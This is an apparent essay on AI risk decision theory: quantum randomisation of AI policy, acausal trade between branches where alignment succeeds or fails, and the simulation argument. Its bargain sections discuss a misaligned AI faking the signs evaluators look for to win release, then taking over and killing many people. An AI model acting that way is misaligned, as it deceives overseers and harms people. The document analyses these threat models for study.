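When two options are exactly tied, tossing a quantum coin doesn't lower expected survival even if many-worlds is false, so it doesn't matter that only 15% of the physicists in *Nature*'s survey chose that interpretation as their favourite. But ties are rare. If the government is 60% confident that restraint is the safe policy, choosing restraint gives an expected survival of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 61%, while tossing a fair quantum coin gives 51%. The coin therefore lowers expected survival by ten percentage points, and if many-worlds is false, the government doesn't get the guarantee in return.

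### Does quantum noise already split decisions?

A quantum coin adds little if the branches already differ. Wallace told Wiblin and Harris that chaotic systems amplify microscopic differences, so the weather is almost certainly different in different branches. Whether a cosmic ray causes a cancer is also a matter of quantum chance. But the brain doesn't seem to randomise decisions in this way. Someone who picks a blue shirt over a white one on a whim may pick the white one in other branches, but a decision made for good reasons probably goes the same way in nearly all the branches that have recently split off.

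Differences between branches build up over time. Random molecular motion influences which genes a child inherits, so after a few generations the branches contain different people, who make different decisions. A government's choice next week therefore varies much less across branches than the same kind of choice a century from now.

This reduces the benefit of the coin. Suppose that noise has already led governments to restrain AI in 30% of the branch weight and to speed it up in 70%. If restraint is safe, 31.4% of the weight survives (30% plus 2% of the other 70%), and if speeding up is safe, 70.6% does. The average is 51% again, but each outcome is about 20 percentage points from it, compared with 49 points when every branch makes the same choice. A quantum coin would remove the remaining 20-point difference.

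Noise is an even bigger problem if the only goal is for at least one branch to survive, because there are so many branches that this is almost certain anyway, counting those of minuscule weight. A supporter can reply that misaligned AI may be like the industrial revolution, which small accidents could hardly have prevented once the conditions for it were in place. The branches that escape misaligned AI by luck would then be few and strange. But the number of branches is undefined, so "few" has to mean low in weight. The goal must then be survival in some minimum share of the weight, such as 1% or 40%, and any such threshold is arbitrary.

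### Outcomes that are determined but unknown

Tossing a quantum coin makes a difference only when survival depends on an unknown fact that is the same in every branch. If all the uncertainty about survival were quantum chance, a policy with a 50% chance of success would succeed in half of the branches, by weight, with or without the coin.

Mathematical facts are the purest case, because they are the same in all branches and no amount of noise can vary them. Suppose nobody knows whether either of two fixed numbers, each a million binary digits long, is the product of exactly two primes. A quantum coin picks one of the numbers, and humanity dies in the branches where that number is such a product. Roughly 1 in 50,000 numbers of this size has this property. If every branch used the first number instead, the chance that nobody survives in any branch would be 1 in 50,000. With the coin, nobody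 survives only if both numbers have the property, which has a probability of about 1 in 2.5 billion. The expected loss is 1 in 50,000 either way.

Some questions about AI may be of this kind. Whether a particular training method produces an AI that shares its makers' goals could depend only on the method, so that the answer is the same in every branch. The laboratory with two designs, one of them safe, faces such a question. Its quantum coin guarantees that the safe design is built in branches with half of the total weight. Ordinary noise might not achieve this if the staff in every branch find the same arguments persuasive.

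### Choosing a research plan by quantum random number

One suggestion is that alignment researchers should use a quantum random number to choose a single plan, then all work on it. Researchers in different branches would then work on different plans.

Suppose exactly one of ten candidate plans would work, and it needs the effort of the whole field. If researchers divide themselves among the plans, as they do now, they fail in every branch. If they all follow one plan chosen by a quantum random number, they are certain to succeed in branches with 10% of the total weight. If they all back the favourite, which has a 20% chance of being right, they succeed either everywhere or nowhere, and the expected success is 20%. Choosing at random therefore halves the expected success, unless the researchers have no idea which plan is best, in which case the expected success is the same either way.

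The assumption that a plan needs every researcher is also doubtful. If a tenth of the field is enough to make the right plan work, dividing the researchers among all ten plans succeeds in every branch. This is a good reason to spread research over several approaches, even if there is only one world. Choosing a plan by quantum random number is attractive only if partial efforts are useless, the plans look about equally promising, and success in a small share of branches is worth far more than those branches' weight would suggest. The last condition would be easier to meet if an aligned AI in a successful branch could improve what happens in the failed ones.

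## Bargains between worlds where alignment succeeds and worlds where it fails

Suppose some branches end up with an aligned AI and others with a misaligned one. Each AI fully controls its own branch and no other. Both might prefer a deal in which the aligned AI uses part of its branch for whatever the misaligned AI wants, and the misaligned AI leaves part of its branch to humans. Nothing can pass between the branches, so this would be a form of acausal trade.

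Pi Rogers develops the idea in the LessWrong post *Even if we lose, we win*, but gives it only about a 50% chance of being right. The argument requires other branches to be real and some of them to resemble ours. Both conditions hold in the many-worlds interpretation, which Blackshaw and Franklin's *Everett Encyclopedia Chapter* describes as having countless alternative realities, some only slightly different from our own and others entirely alien.

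### Sharing the winnings of a coin toss

Rogers begins with two people, Alice and Bob, who have $10 each. Their utility is the logarithm of their bank balance, so each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. A fair coin gives another $10 to Alice if it lands heads and to Bob if it lands tails. Each of them has an expected utility of

½ ln 10 + ½ ln 20 = 2.65,

which is as good as having $14.14 for certain. If the winner pays the loser $5, both end up with $15 whatever happens, and ln 15 is 2.71. The deal is worth 86 cents to each of them, although it adds no money.

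Alice and Bob could easily sign a contract before the coin toss. In the case that matters for AI, they can't talk and the coin has already landed. Alice has won, and Bob would have paid her only if the coin had landed tails. Rogers's solution requires each of them to know the other's source code. Each program pays if it can prove that the other would pay in its place. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that two such programs do find the proofs and both pay, even though the condition looks circular.

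Alice also needs a decision theory under which she pays after winning. An updateless agent pays because that policy looked best before the toss, even if only one result ever occurs. An evidential agent who has seen heads pays only if she thinks the tails branch is real and cares about the Alice in it, because her paying is then evidence that Bob keeps his side of the bargain there. Whether many-worlds is true therefore matters more to an evidential agent than to an updateless one.

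### A 10% chance of alignment

Rogers then supposes that humanity has a 10% chance of solving alignment in time. In the other 90% of worlds, people build an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, a standard example of a goal unrelated to ours. In each world, the winner gives the loser a share of that world equal to the loser's chance of winning, so every world ends up as 10% utopia and 90% paperclips.

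Logarithmic utility doesn't work here because humans in a paperclip world have nothing, whereas Alice and Bob still had $10 when they lost. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so any deal that left humans a single atom would be infinitely better than no deal. The square root is also concave, but it is finite at zero. The table gives the expected utilities when both sides value a share x of a branch in the same way.

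| Utility of a share x | Humans, no deal | Humans, deal | AI, no deal | AI, deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √x (concave) | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| x (linear) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| x² (convex) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

With square-root utility, humans more than triple their score and the AI gains about 5%. With linear utility, the deal moves resources around without benefiting either side. With convex utility, both sides prefer a chance of a whole universe to a guaranteed part of one, so they make no deal.

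Rogers concludes that an AI with convex utility will not trade at all. That is true if the trade leaves each side's expected resources unchanged, but humans with concave values could offer more. If they gave the AI half of each branch they win in return for 1.3% of each branch the AI wins, a convex AI's score would rise from 0.900 to 0.902, and the humans' score (with square-root utility) would rise from 0.10 to 0.17. A linear AI would accept less generous terms. The bargain therefore depends more on the shape of human values than on that of the AI's.

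The concavity here is also easier to defend than the kind that would justify tossing a quantum coin, because it applies to resources within a branch rather than to branch weight. Someone who accepts the Deutsch–Wallace argument can therefore agree to the bargain.

Humans still have a reason to work on alignment, because their share of every branch depends on how often they succeed. With square-root utility, raising the chance of success from 10% to 11% adds 0.010 to the human score without a deal and 0.015 with one. Above a 25% chance of success, further alignment work is less valuable with the deal than without it. Rogers also wonders, with much less confidence, whether the bargain makes it good to speed up AI development. It doesn't if faster development lowers the chance of alignment, since the human share then falls too.

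### Why a misaligned AI would pay

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues against the hope that a sophisticated AI would leave humans something out of a general spirit of cooperation. Agents that use updateless decision theory or its relatives cooperate only when cooperating gets them more of what they want. If such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the agent defects, because the rock does the same thing whatever the agent does.

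Soares thinks that humans who release a misaligned AI are like the rock. Suppose a team examines an AI and estimates a 50% chance that it will later hand over half the universe. They release it, because 25% of the universe in expectation is more than they hope to get from the next AI. But the team would also have released many treacherous AIs that look the same to them. Once free, the AI gains nothing by sharing and can make twice as many paperclips if it keeps everything. For the AI to have a reason to share, the team's decision would have to depend on what this particular AI will do in the distant future, and the AI has a strong incentive to fake the signs they look for. People who understood AI minds well enough to detect this could probably build an aligned AI instead.

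This is a strong argument against a bargain between present-day humans and an AI on their own computers. But in the bargain between branches, an aligned superintelligence does the checking, and it may be as good at reading code as the AI it deals with. David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, complains that Soares's post leaves out this stronger version, although Soares grudgingly accepted in the comments that it might work.

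Soares also doubts that the winners would want to trade. They could get half a universe of good things by using their resources themselves instead of trading them away. A reader of Rogers's post made the similar point that the winning branches give up whatever the losing branches gain. In the 10% case, humans control 10% of all resources, measured by branch weight, with or without the deal. Rogers accepts this and compares the deal to insurance, which lowers a customer's expected money but raises their expected utility.

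The disagreement is about whether human values are concave. Soares guesses that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, which would make them convex. Matolcsi admits the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants as much wellbeing as possible, wherever it is. But many people care a great deal about whether their friends and children are killed, and very little about a few extra planets in the far future. If the winning civilisation lets individuals use their own share as they like, a small minority could give up enough to secure the rescue. This argument seems right for a deal that secures only survival, but it doesn't show that humanity would trade away 90% of its universe.

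### A 20% credence is not 20% of branches

In Rogers's example, the aligned AI must hold 10% of the branch weight. But a 20% credence in alignment, like the 98% risk in the earlier coin example, can reflect ignorance rather than a share of branches. A forecaster may think there is a 20% chance that nearly every branch succeeds and an 80% chance that nearly every branch fails. Either few branches would then need rescue, or few would contain an aligned AI that could provide it.

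Soares suspects that our situation is like this, and compares it to the speed of light. We should give more than a one-in-a-billion chance that something can travel faster than light, but that doesn't mean one photon in every billion does.

He illustrates the consequences with a rough calculation in which success requires 75 independent quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds. The winning branches then have a total weight of 2<sup>−75</sup>, or about 1 in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup>. An AI with linear utility gives up resources in the losing branches only if it gains at least as much elsewhere, after weighting. Even if the winners give it everything they have, it will give up at most 2<sup>−75</sup> of the reachable universe, which is one star if the reachable universe contains 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars. The number of stars is uncertain, but a tenfold error would change the number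 of events that corresponds to one star by only three or four. An AI with square-root utility would give up two stars.

Humans might settle for less than a star of their own, but sparing them could deprive the AI of more than one. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, keeping people physically alive would mainly slow the AI's industrial expansion, probably by less than a month. This delay would lose the AI well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Keeping people only as uploads (digital copies of their minds) might take a trillionth. The table shows how many 50/50 events can stand between us and successful alignment before an AI that values resources linearly refuses the bargain.

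| What the AI gives up | Share of its resources | Limit if winners pay everything | Limit if winners pay 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 2<sup>−75</sup> | 75 events | 68 events |
| Enough to keep people physically alive | 10<sup>−9</sup> | 29 events | 23 events |
| Enough to keep people as uploads | 10<sup>−12</sup> | 39 events | 33 events |

A limit of 75 is therefore too generous for the bargain most people would want. For physical survival, the winning weight must be at least about one in ten million if the winners are willing to give up 1% of what they own.

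Rogers concedes that the proposal fails if the uncertainty about alignment is logical, that is, about facts that are the same in every branch. An AI looking back might find that researchers chose the same bad plans in almost every branch. Rogers therefore suggests that researchers use a quantum random number to choose a plan. In the earlier example with ten candidate plans, this lowered the expected chance of success from 20% for the favourite plan to 10%.

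A bargain can reverse that result. If humans have square-root utility and the AI trades on Rogers's terms, the random choice scores √0.1, or 0.32. The favourite still scores 0.20, because if it fails, it fails in every branch, and there is no winning branch whose resources could be traded for a rescue. With linear utility, the favourite still scores higher, 0.20 to 0.10. If none of the listed plans works, randomising achieves nothing.

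A bolder reply is that an updateless AI would bargain using the forecaster's original 20%, ignoring what it has since learned about the difficulty of alignment, much as it might ignore a digit of pi it had looked up. But it would then give up real resources for a benefit in a world that cannot exist. Researchers have not agreed on how much of its knowledge an updateless agent should ignore, so this reply is weak support for a plan.

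### Starting further back

Matolcsi sees no reason to measure the chance of success from the present moment. Branches that split from ours 200 years ago have had longer to diverge, and more of them may succeed.

2<sup>−75</sup> looks much too small if we go back even a few decades. If one able researcher lowers the risk of failure by 1 in 10 billion, the few quantum events that decide whether such a person exists change the winning weight by trillions of times 2<sup>−75</sup>. Soares agrees that the odds improve quickly as one goes back, but he thinks the winners may also care less about the losers, because they are no longer the same people, and that they have many more failed populations to consider.

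The winners must also work out who needs rescuing. They can imagine endless human civilisations that might have failed, but only some of these have appreciable weight, and giving resources on behalf of the others achieves nothing. Each yes-or-no fact about us that the winners can't work out halves the amount that reaches our AI. Suppose that 1% of the branch weight since 1800 succeeds and that sparing us takes a billionth of the AI's resources. If the winners know everything relevant, they need to give one ten-millionth of what they have. With 10 facts unresolved, they must give about 0.01%, and with 24 they would need more than they own. Soares guesses that more than 50 would remain, although nobody has a reliable way to estimate this. Matolcsi's version of the bargain makes the offer to AIs inside simulations to try to avoid this guesswork.

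Matolcsi also doesn't require the winners to share any of our history. They can be any civilisation similar enough to ours that proposals like this one are evidence that it would make the same offer. The bargain then no longer depends on quantum branches, because the winners could live in our own branch, on a planet too far away for us ever to see.

The bargain instead needs a large world. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which analyses a related kind of cooperation, describes it as probable that the universe contains vast numbers of civilisations that cannot affect one another. Either many-worlds or a large world could provide a partner. Someone with a 40% credence in many-worlds and an 80% credence in a large world, who treats the two as independent, has an 88% credence that at least one is true.

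These bargains also require some distant civilisations to succeed at alignment, which a large universe does not guarantee. The mathematics is the same everywhere, so if alignment is too hard for any civilisation like ours, it is too hard for our near-copies in every galaxy. The civilisations that succeed would then have to be more capable than we are, and so less like us, which gives them less reason to care whether humans in particular survive.

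### Many goals and other decision theories

The paperclip example assumes that the winners know what the losing AI wants. Soares objects that misaligned AIs may want many different things. Perhaps humans win in 1% of branches, an AI that wants paperclips wins in another 1%, one that wants giant gold obelisks wins in another, and so on.

A wide variety of AI goals doesn't by itself prevent a deal. Suppose humans and 99 kinds of AI each win in branches holding 1% of the total weight, and all have square-root utility. If every branch is split equally among the 100 goals, each party's score rises from 0.01 to 0.10. But the winners may not know what the other goals are. If they divide the resources they give up equally among 1,000 candidate goals and only 99 are real, about nine-tenths of those resources are wasted, and the rescue requires about ten times as much.

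Humans may also hate some of the goals. An AI that wants suffering could trade for a share of every branch on the same terms as anyone else. Rogers therefore has to assume that AIs with values opposed to ours have less total weight than aligned ones.

The bargain also fails if the misaligned AI uses causal decision theory, because its actions have no effect in other branches. Rogers expected a superintelligence to adopt a better theory once it noticed that doing so would better serve its goals. A commenter objected that a causal agent would change itself only to benefit from predictions that the change could still affect, so it would have no reason to start honouring bargains with branches that had already split off. Rogers accepted the point. But an AI trained on human behaviour may not start out as a causal agent. People vote in large elections and keep promises to strangers, and an AI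 could learn the reasoning behind these habits.

Difficulty in predicting the other side matters less when keeping people alive takes few resources. Suppose that the winners hold 1% of the weight and offer one part in 100,000 of their resources. If a linear AI's choice settles whether the winners hand over those resources, its weighted gain from sparing people is 100 times its loss. It should therefore accept even if its choice raises the chance that they do so by only slightly more than one percentage point.

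Agreeing on terms may be harder. In the 10% case with square-root utility, both sides gain from any fixed human share between 1% and 19%. Rogers expects them to settle on 10%, because it is the obvious fair split and each side would have a policy of discouraging greedier demands. Another commenter fears that superintelligences would race to commit first. If a misaligned AI had irrevocably demanded 98% of every branch, the aligned AI would have to choose between 2% and no deal, and 2% is better for humans.

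Redwood Research lists several reasons why a misaligned AI might spare people, including that it could trade with other branches, that it cares about humans a little, or that it expects aliens to compensate it for keeping them alive. Redwood estimates an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motivation of some kind to spare people. One reader gave trade with successful human branches only about a 1% chance, because those branches would be too sparse to have much to offer.

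Even an AI that accepts the bargain may kill many people while taking over. Compensation worth slightly more than a billionth of its resources is enough to make it slow its factories, but not to make it accept a lower chance of winning. Redwood Research guesses that the takeover itself would kill about a quarter of all people on average, even if the industrial expansion afterwards does not wipe out humanity.

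## The simulation argument and the physical objections to it

Matolcsi's version of the bargain makes its offer to AIs inside simulations, so it needs an AI that can't be sure its own world is real. Humans may be in the same position. The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we live inside a computer simulation run by someone else, and a world that nobody simulates is called base reality. The main argument for taking the hypothesis seriously comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom. As Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, restates it, at least one of these claims is true:

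- Humanity will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", meaning technologically mature.
- Posthuman civilisations hardly ever run significant numbers of simulations of their own evolutionary past, or of variations on it.
- We almost certainly live in a simulation.

The argument depends on the fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated. Let f<sub>P</sub> be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, f<sub>I</sub> the fraction of those that simulate their past, and N the average number of simulations that each of these runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one, then

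f<sub>sim</sub> = (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N) / (f<sub>P</sub> × f<sub>I</sub> × N + 1)

Suppose that 1% of civilisations become posthuman, 1% of those run simulations, and each of these runs a million. There are then 100 simulated histories for every real one, and 99% of people are simulated. If each runs only 1,000, 9% of people are simulated. Bostrom expects the number of simulations to be so large that at least one of three alternatives holds: almost no civilisations become posthuman, almost no posthuman civilisations run simulations, or almost everyone is simulated.

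The formula also assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many early inhabitants as those that don't. If one civilisation in ten runs 1,000 simulations of its early history, but the other nine each had a million times as many early inhabitants as it did, almost no one lives in a simulation. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a patch for this problem in 2011.

The argument doesn't show which alternative is true. Bostrom thinks the evidence for and against each is weak, and that most people who find one of them obvious are overconfident. He gives the simulation hypothesis a "substantial probability" without a figure, though Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that he put it at about 20% in 2005. Evidence could change this probability indirectly. If humanity came close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, extinction would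 look less likely to be the general rule, and the other two alternatives would look more likely.

### The cost of simulating a world

Bostrom's 2003 paper estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10<sup>42</sup> operations per second. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) estimates that simulating one human mind takes 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. One hundred billion lives of 50 years each would total about 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> seconds. Even at the highest estimate per mind, the planet-mass computer could simulate all of them in less than a fiftieth of a second, not counting the computation needed to simulate the world around them.

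Vazza (2025) examines the surroundings in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. He starts from the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region can hold given its radius and energy. For Earth, the bound is about 10<sup>75</sup> bits. Erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the computer's temperature. At the temperature of the microwave background, 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, this minimum is 2.6 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules. Describing Earth in full detail therefore takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>52</sup> joules, as much as converting 140,000 suns entirely into energy would release. The simulators would have to use roughly the same amount again at every time step. Simulating the observable universe in full detail would take more energy than it contains.

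Vazza also considers a low-resolution simulation of Earth, with no more detail than human experiments can detect. Cosmic rays probe extremely small scales, but only in the atmosphere, so simulators could omit fine detail from the planet's interior. He rules this out using high-energy neutrinos from distant galaxies, which pass through the whole planet before the IceCube detector at the South Pole registers a few of them. Setting up this simulation takes only as much energy as the Sun radiates in two minutes, but even a black hole used as the fastest possible computer would need geological ages to simulate one second.

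Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. The companion post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that simulators need to produce only convincing experiences, not a planet. Bostrom makes the same reply, and his 2003 paper had already said that simulating the whole universe at the quantum level was infeasible and suggested leaving out the inside of the Earth. On this view, the simulators have to make IceCube's readings look right, but they needn't track a neutrino through 12,000 kilometres of rock.

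Vazza answers that once several people do experiments and compare results, keeping their experiences consistent soon becomes as demanding as simulating the planet. The companion post objects that he asserts this without showing it. His point holds to some extent when people can check a result for themselves. If a computer in our world factors a large number, the simulators have to supply the correct factors, which may take them as much computing as it takes us. But the minimum computing the simulators need then depends on how much computing people do, not on the number of atoms in the Earth, so Vazza's figures don't refute Bostrom's premise.

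One could also reply that the simulators live under different laws of physics. Vazza concedes that some sets of physical constants would make the simulation feasible, though they differ from ours by many orders of magnitude, and says that if the laws were entirely different, the question could not be tested scientifically. This reply saves the simulation hypothesis but weakens the argument for it. Bostrom estimates the number of simulations from what computers could do under the physics we observe. If the simulators' physics is nothing like ours, we can infer little from that estimate about how many simulations they run.

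### Gödel's theorem and the universe as a program

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that no computer, however powerful, could simulate the universe. They treat a complete theory of physics as a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent system of this kind that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They think that some physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole, are among these truths, so no algorithm could fully describe reality. Since a simulation is an algorithm, they conclude that the universe isn't a simulation.

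Critics reject the inference from limits on what a theory can prove to limits on what a computer can run. *Provability vs. Execution*, a short independent comment (Redden, 2025), illustrates the difference with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down, but a laptop can run any pattern because it only has to work out each cell's next state. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to show that getting from one moment to the next in nature requires solving an undecidable problem. Nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

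The physicist David Wolpert also points out that some properties of physical systems are undecidable, but that experimenters can't measure them. Nobody has proposed an experiment on a closed, fully specified system whose result a computer could not, in principle, predict. The argument from Gödel's theorem therefore fails unless someone discovers a new kind of physics.

In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), Wolpert asks what follows if universes behave like computations. He assumes that a computer program can work out how a universe evolves, and that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program, with as much time and memory as it needs. If our universe is computable and another universe contains such a computer, the other universe can simulate ours.

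A universe that satisfies both assumptions can also simulate itself. Because the computer is part of the universe, it has to simulate itself too, which seems to require an endless series of nested simulations. Wolpert avoids this regress with Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can use its own complete description. The computer starts with such a program, a description of everything outside itself, and a time interval, such as one hour. It then calculates the state of the universe an hour after the start, including its own memory at that moment. The calculation takes longer than an hour, so the memory it describes contains a half-finished calculation. In Wolpert's view, the people in the simulation and the people running it would both be us, and it would be meaningless to ask which are the originals.

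The proof concerns what is logically possible, and Wolpert doesn't claim that our universe meets its conditions. If dark energy stays constant, only a finite amount of matter is within reach, so no one could build a computer whose memory can keep growing. Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) further concludes that simulations within simulations need not become weaker at each level. This too depends on unlimited resources, because simulators with a fixed supply of computing power have to divide it among all the levels below them.

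### Could a program have experiences?

If simulated people aren't conscious, anyone who has experiences can conclude that they are not simulated. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. Only 66 people answered the question, and those who choose to work on digital minds presumably take them more seriously than most people do.

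*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) repeats the philosopher John Searle's objection that a simulated mind isn't a mind, just as a perfect simulation of a kidney doesn't filter blood and a simulated storm doesn't get the computer wet. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) partly agrees. It accepts that a film of a brain isn't conscious and that a machine that only copies a person's outward behaviour may not be either, but it argues that a machine could be conscious if its physical parts had the right internal organisation of causes and effects.

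Searle's examples are convincing because filtering and wetting happen to liquids. Other activities still happen when simulated; a simulated pocket calculator, for example, really does add. The dispute is over whether having experiences is more like filtering blood or more like adding, and no experiment has settled it.

### Which observer am I?

Bostrom's remaining premise is about self-locating belief, which is belief about which of several observers one is, as distinct from belief about what the world contains. If a fraction f<sub>sim</sub> of the people with experiences like yours are simulated, and you can't tell which kind you are, he holds that your credence in being simulated should equal f<sub>sim</sub>. (In an infinite world this fraction may be undefined, which is one of several problems with infinite totals.)

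A common objection is that we may live early in history, before anyone has built the simulations. Bostrom replies that people in a simulated 21st century can make the same guess, and if they far outnumber the unsimulated people, almost everyone who makes it is wrong.

When the number of simulations is unknown, the probability that you are in one depends on the rule you use for self-locating belief. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from a reference class of observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were randomly selected from all observers who might exist, which makes a theory more probable in proportion to the number of observers in your position that it predicts.

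Two theories might seem equally likely before you take your own existence into account. One predicts one real Earth and no simulations. The other predicts one real Earth and 99 simulated ones, each with the same number of people.

| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the simulations exist | 50% | 99% |
| Credence that you are in one | 49.5% | 98% |

Both rules have awkward consequences. Bostrom's best-known objection to self-indication is the story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two remaining theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other, and are about to run an experiment to decide between them. The philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because self-indication already makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely.

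Self-sampling avoids this, but its results depend on who belongs in the reference class. Suppose one theory predicts 10 billion humans, and a rival theory predicts the same 10 billion humans plus 990 billion aliens who know they aren't human. If the class includes the aliens, a random member has a 1% chance of being human under the rival theory, so being human is strong evidence against it. If the class includes only humans, being human isn't evidence for or against either theory.

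The astronomer David Kipping's estimate of the odds that we live in a simulation shows how much depends on the prior probabilities. According to Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?*, Kipping merges Bostrom's first two alternatives into one hypothesis, that there are no simulations. He gives this hypothesis and its opposite, that simulations exist, a prior probability of one half each. He then uses the fact that we have not created any simulated conscious beings. This is certain if nobody creates them, and likely even if simulations exist, because computing power runs out at the lower levels of nested simulations and most simulated worlds can't run their own.

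With 100 worlds in all, for instance, of which 90 run no simulations, Kipping's method gives

P(no simulations) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 53%

The only base reality in this example runs simulations and we do not, so if simulations exist, we must be in a simulated world. Our chance of being in base reality is therefore also 53%, and it gets closer to 50% as the share of worlds that run no simulations rises. If we created conscious simulations ourselves, we would refute the hypothesis that there are none. We would then be in one of the ten worlds that run simulations, with a 10% chance of being in the base one. With more levels of simulation, that chance would be much lower.

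Bostrom objects to the equal priors. Dividing the probability equally among his three original alternatives would give the simulation hypothesis one third, and other divisions could give any result. Wolpert adds that nobody can spread probability evenly over all computable universes, because infinitely many equal shares can't add up to 1. Kipping himself says Occam's razor favours base reality, because nested simulations are a much more complicated hypothesis. The 50% figure thus reflects a lack of evidence rather than a measurement.

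### Does the argument undermine itself?

Schwarz, in *Are we living in a computer simulation?*, rejects the principle that we should consider ourselves equally likely to be any of the observers whose situation we cannot distinguish from our own. The simulation argument relies on what we know about physics, computers and the brain. But if we live in a simulation, we learned these things from an artificial world, and they may not be true of the world that contains the computer. Accepting the argument's conclusion therefore removes the reason for accepting its premise.

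He compares this with an argument about Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance out of randomly moving matter, complete with false memories. Suppose that physics as we know it implies that 99% of the beings with your experiences are Boltzmann brains. Spreading credence evenly then requires

P(Boltzmann brain and Physics) = 0.99 × P(Physics)

where "Physics" is everything we take ourselves to know about the physical world, including that we live on a planet. Boltzmann brains don't live on planets, so the left side is zero, and P(Physics) must be zero too. One has to give up either physics or the even spread of credence, and Schwarz thinks the choice is obvious.

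A less extreme version applies to simulations. Suppose our physics implies that 99% of people like us are simulated, but simulated people have only a 1% chance of observing the true physics of base reality. By the same reasoning, our credence that base reality has the physics we observe can then be at most about 1%.

Bostrom replies that the three-way conclusion still holds. If we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the argument works as before. This is a good defence of the claim that at least one alternative is true, but it gives no reason to favour the simulation hypothesis over the other two.

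A better answer to Schwarz comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that trees and tables in a simulation are real because they cause our experiences and affect one another just as unsimulated ones would. Most of our beliefs about the world would then be true, and our only mistake would be to think that nothing lies beyond it. Schwarz admits that on this view the simulation argument may not undermine itself. He still gives simulations a negligible probability, as he does the idea that undetectable angels fill the café where he is writing.

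Schwarz's position would be harder to maintain if we could observe simulations of this kind. If a laboratory ran a million simulations of last Tuesday with conscious inhabitants, the inhabitants could all use his reasoning to conclude that they were real, and they would all be wrong.

### The risk of being switched off

Someone who runs a simulation can also end it. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2020), by the philosopher Preston Greene, examines two things that might provoke this, one of which is building simulations of our own. Bostrom suggests that if a simulated civilisation starts to use too much computing power, its simulators might intervene or end the simulation, though not necessarily the lives of the people in it. Greene argues that this risk is a reason to doubt that simulation technology is worth creating. It is also a reason to think our world is real, since other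 civilisations may have decided against simulations because of the same risk.

The other possible trigger is an experiment that reveals the simulation. Physicists have proposed looking for a preferred direction in the arrival of high-energy cosmic rays, which might be a sign that space is simulated on a grid. If the simulators want to learn how real civilisations develop, a civilisation that knows it is simulated is less useful to them, and they might stop the program.

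As an illustration, suppose there is a 20% chance that we live in a simulation, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the experiment exposes it, and a 1-in-10 chance that the simulators then end it. The combined risk is 1 in 50,000, or 160,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Few experiments would justify that risk. But nobody has any evidence for the 1-in-1,000 and 1-in-10 estimates, and the simulators might equally be waiting for their subjects to find out.

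Bostrom agrees that not running a conclusive test would be wiser, but he doubts that anyone could design one. Advanced simulators would not need a crude grid, and they could fake the readings. Astronomers have so far seen no preferred direction in cosmic rays, according to Scientific American. Bostrom adds that merely discussing the simulation argument is safe, because real civilisations discuss it too.

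### What happens to the value of the far future

Bostrom generally advises people who may be simulated to act much as they would otherwise. Brian Tomasik finds a larger effect on long-term plans in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Some altruists think almost all the value of their actions lies in influencing the next billions of years, when far more minds may exist than today. Simulated people probably have no such influence. Simulating a planet-sized computer takes at least a planet-sized computer, so most simulations of our century are likely to end before their inhabitants settle space. But helping people or animals now does some good in base reality and in every detailed simulation that runs long enough.

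His calculation uses five quantities:

- E is the amount of conscious experience on Earth in the next century or two.
- N is the average amount in a civilisation's far future.
- F is the share of that far-future experience that belongs to simulations of planets at our stage.
- T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of far-future experience, which may be more intense and easier to control.
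- D is a discount for the difficulty of having any reliable effect so far ahead.

For every real Earth, with E units of experience, there are F × N units in simulations of planets like ours. The probability of being real is therefore E / (E + F × N). Far-future work is worth N × T × D to a real person and nothing to a simulated one, while short-term work is worth E to both. The value of far-future work relative to short-term work is then

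[E / (E + F × N)] × (N × T × D / E) = T × D / (E/N + F)

Making the far future larger no longer raises this ratio without limit. A larger N raises the stakes, but it also adds simulations, which lowers the chance of being real by almost the same factor.

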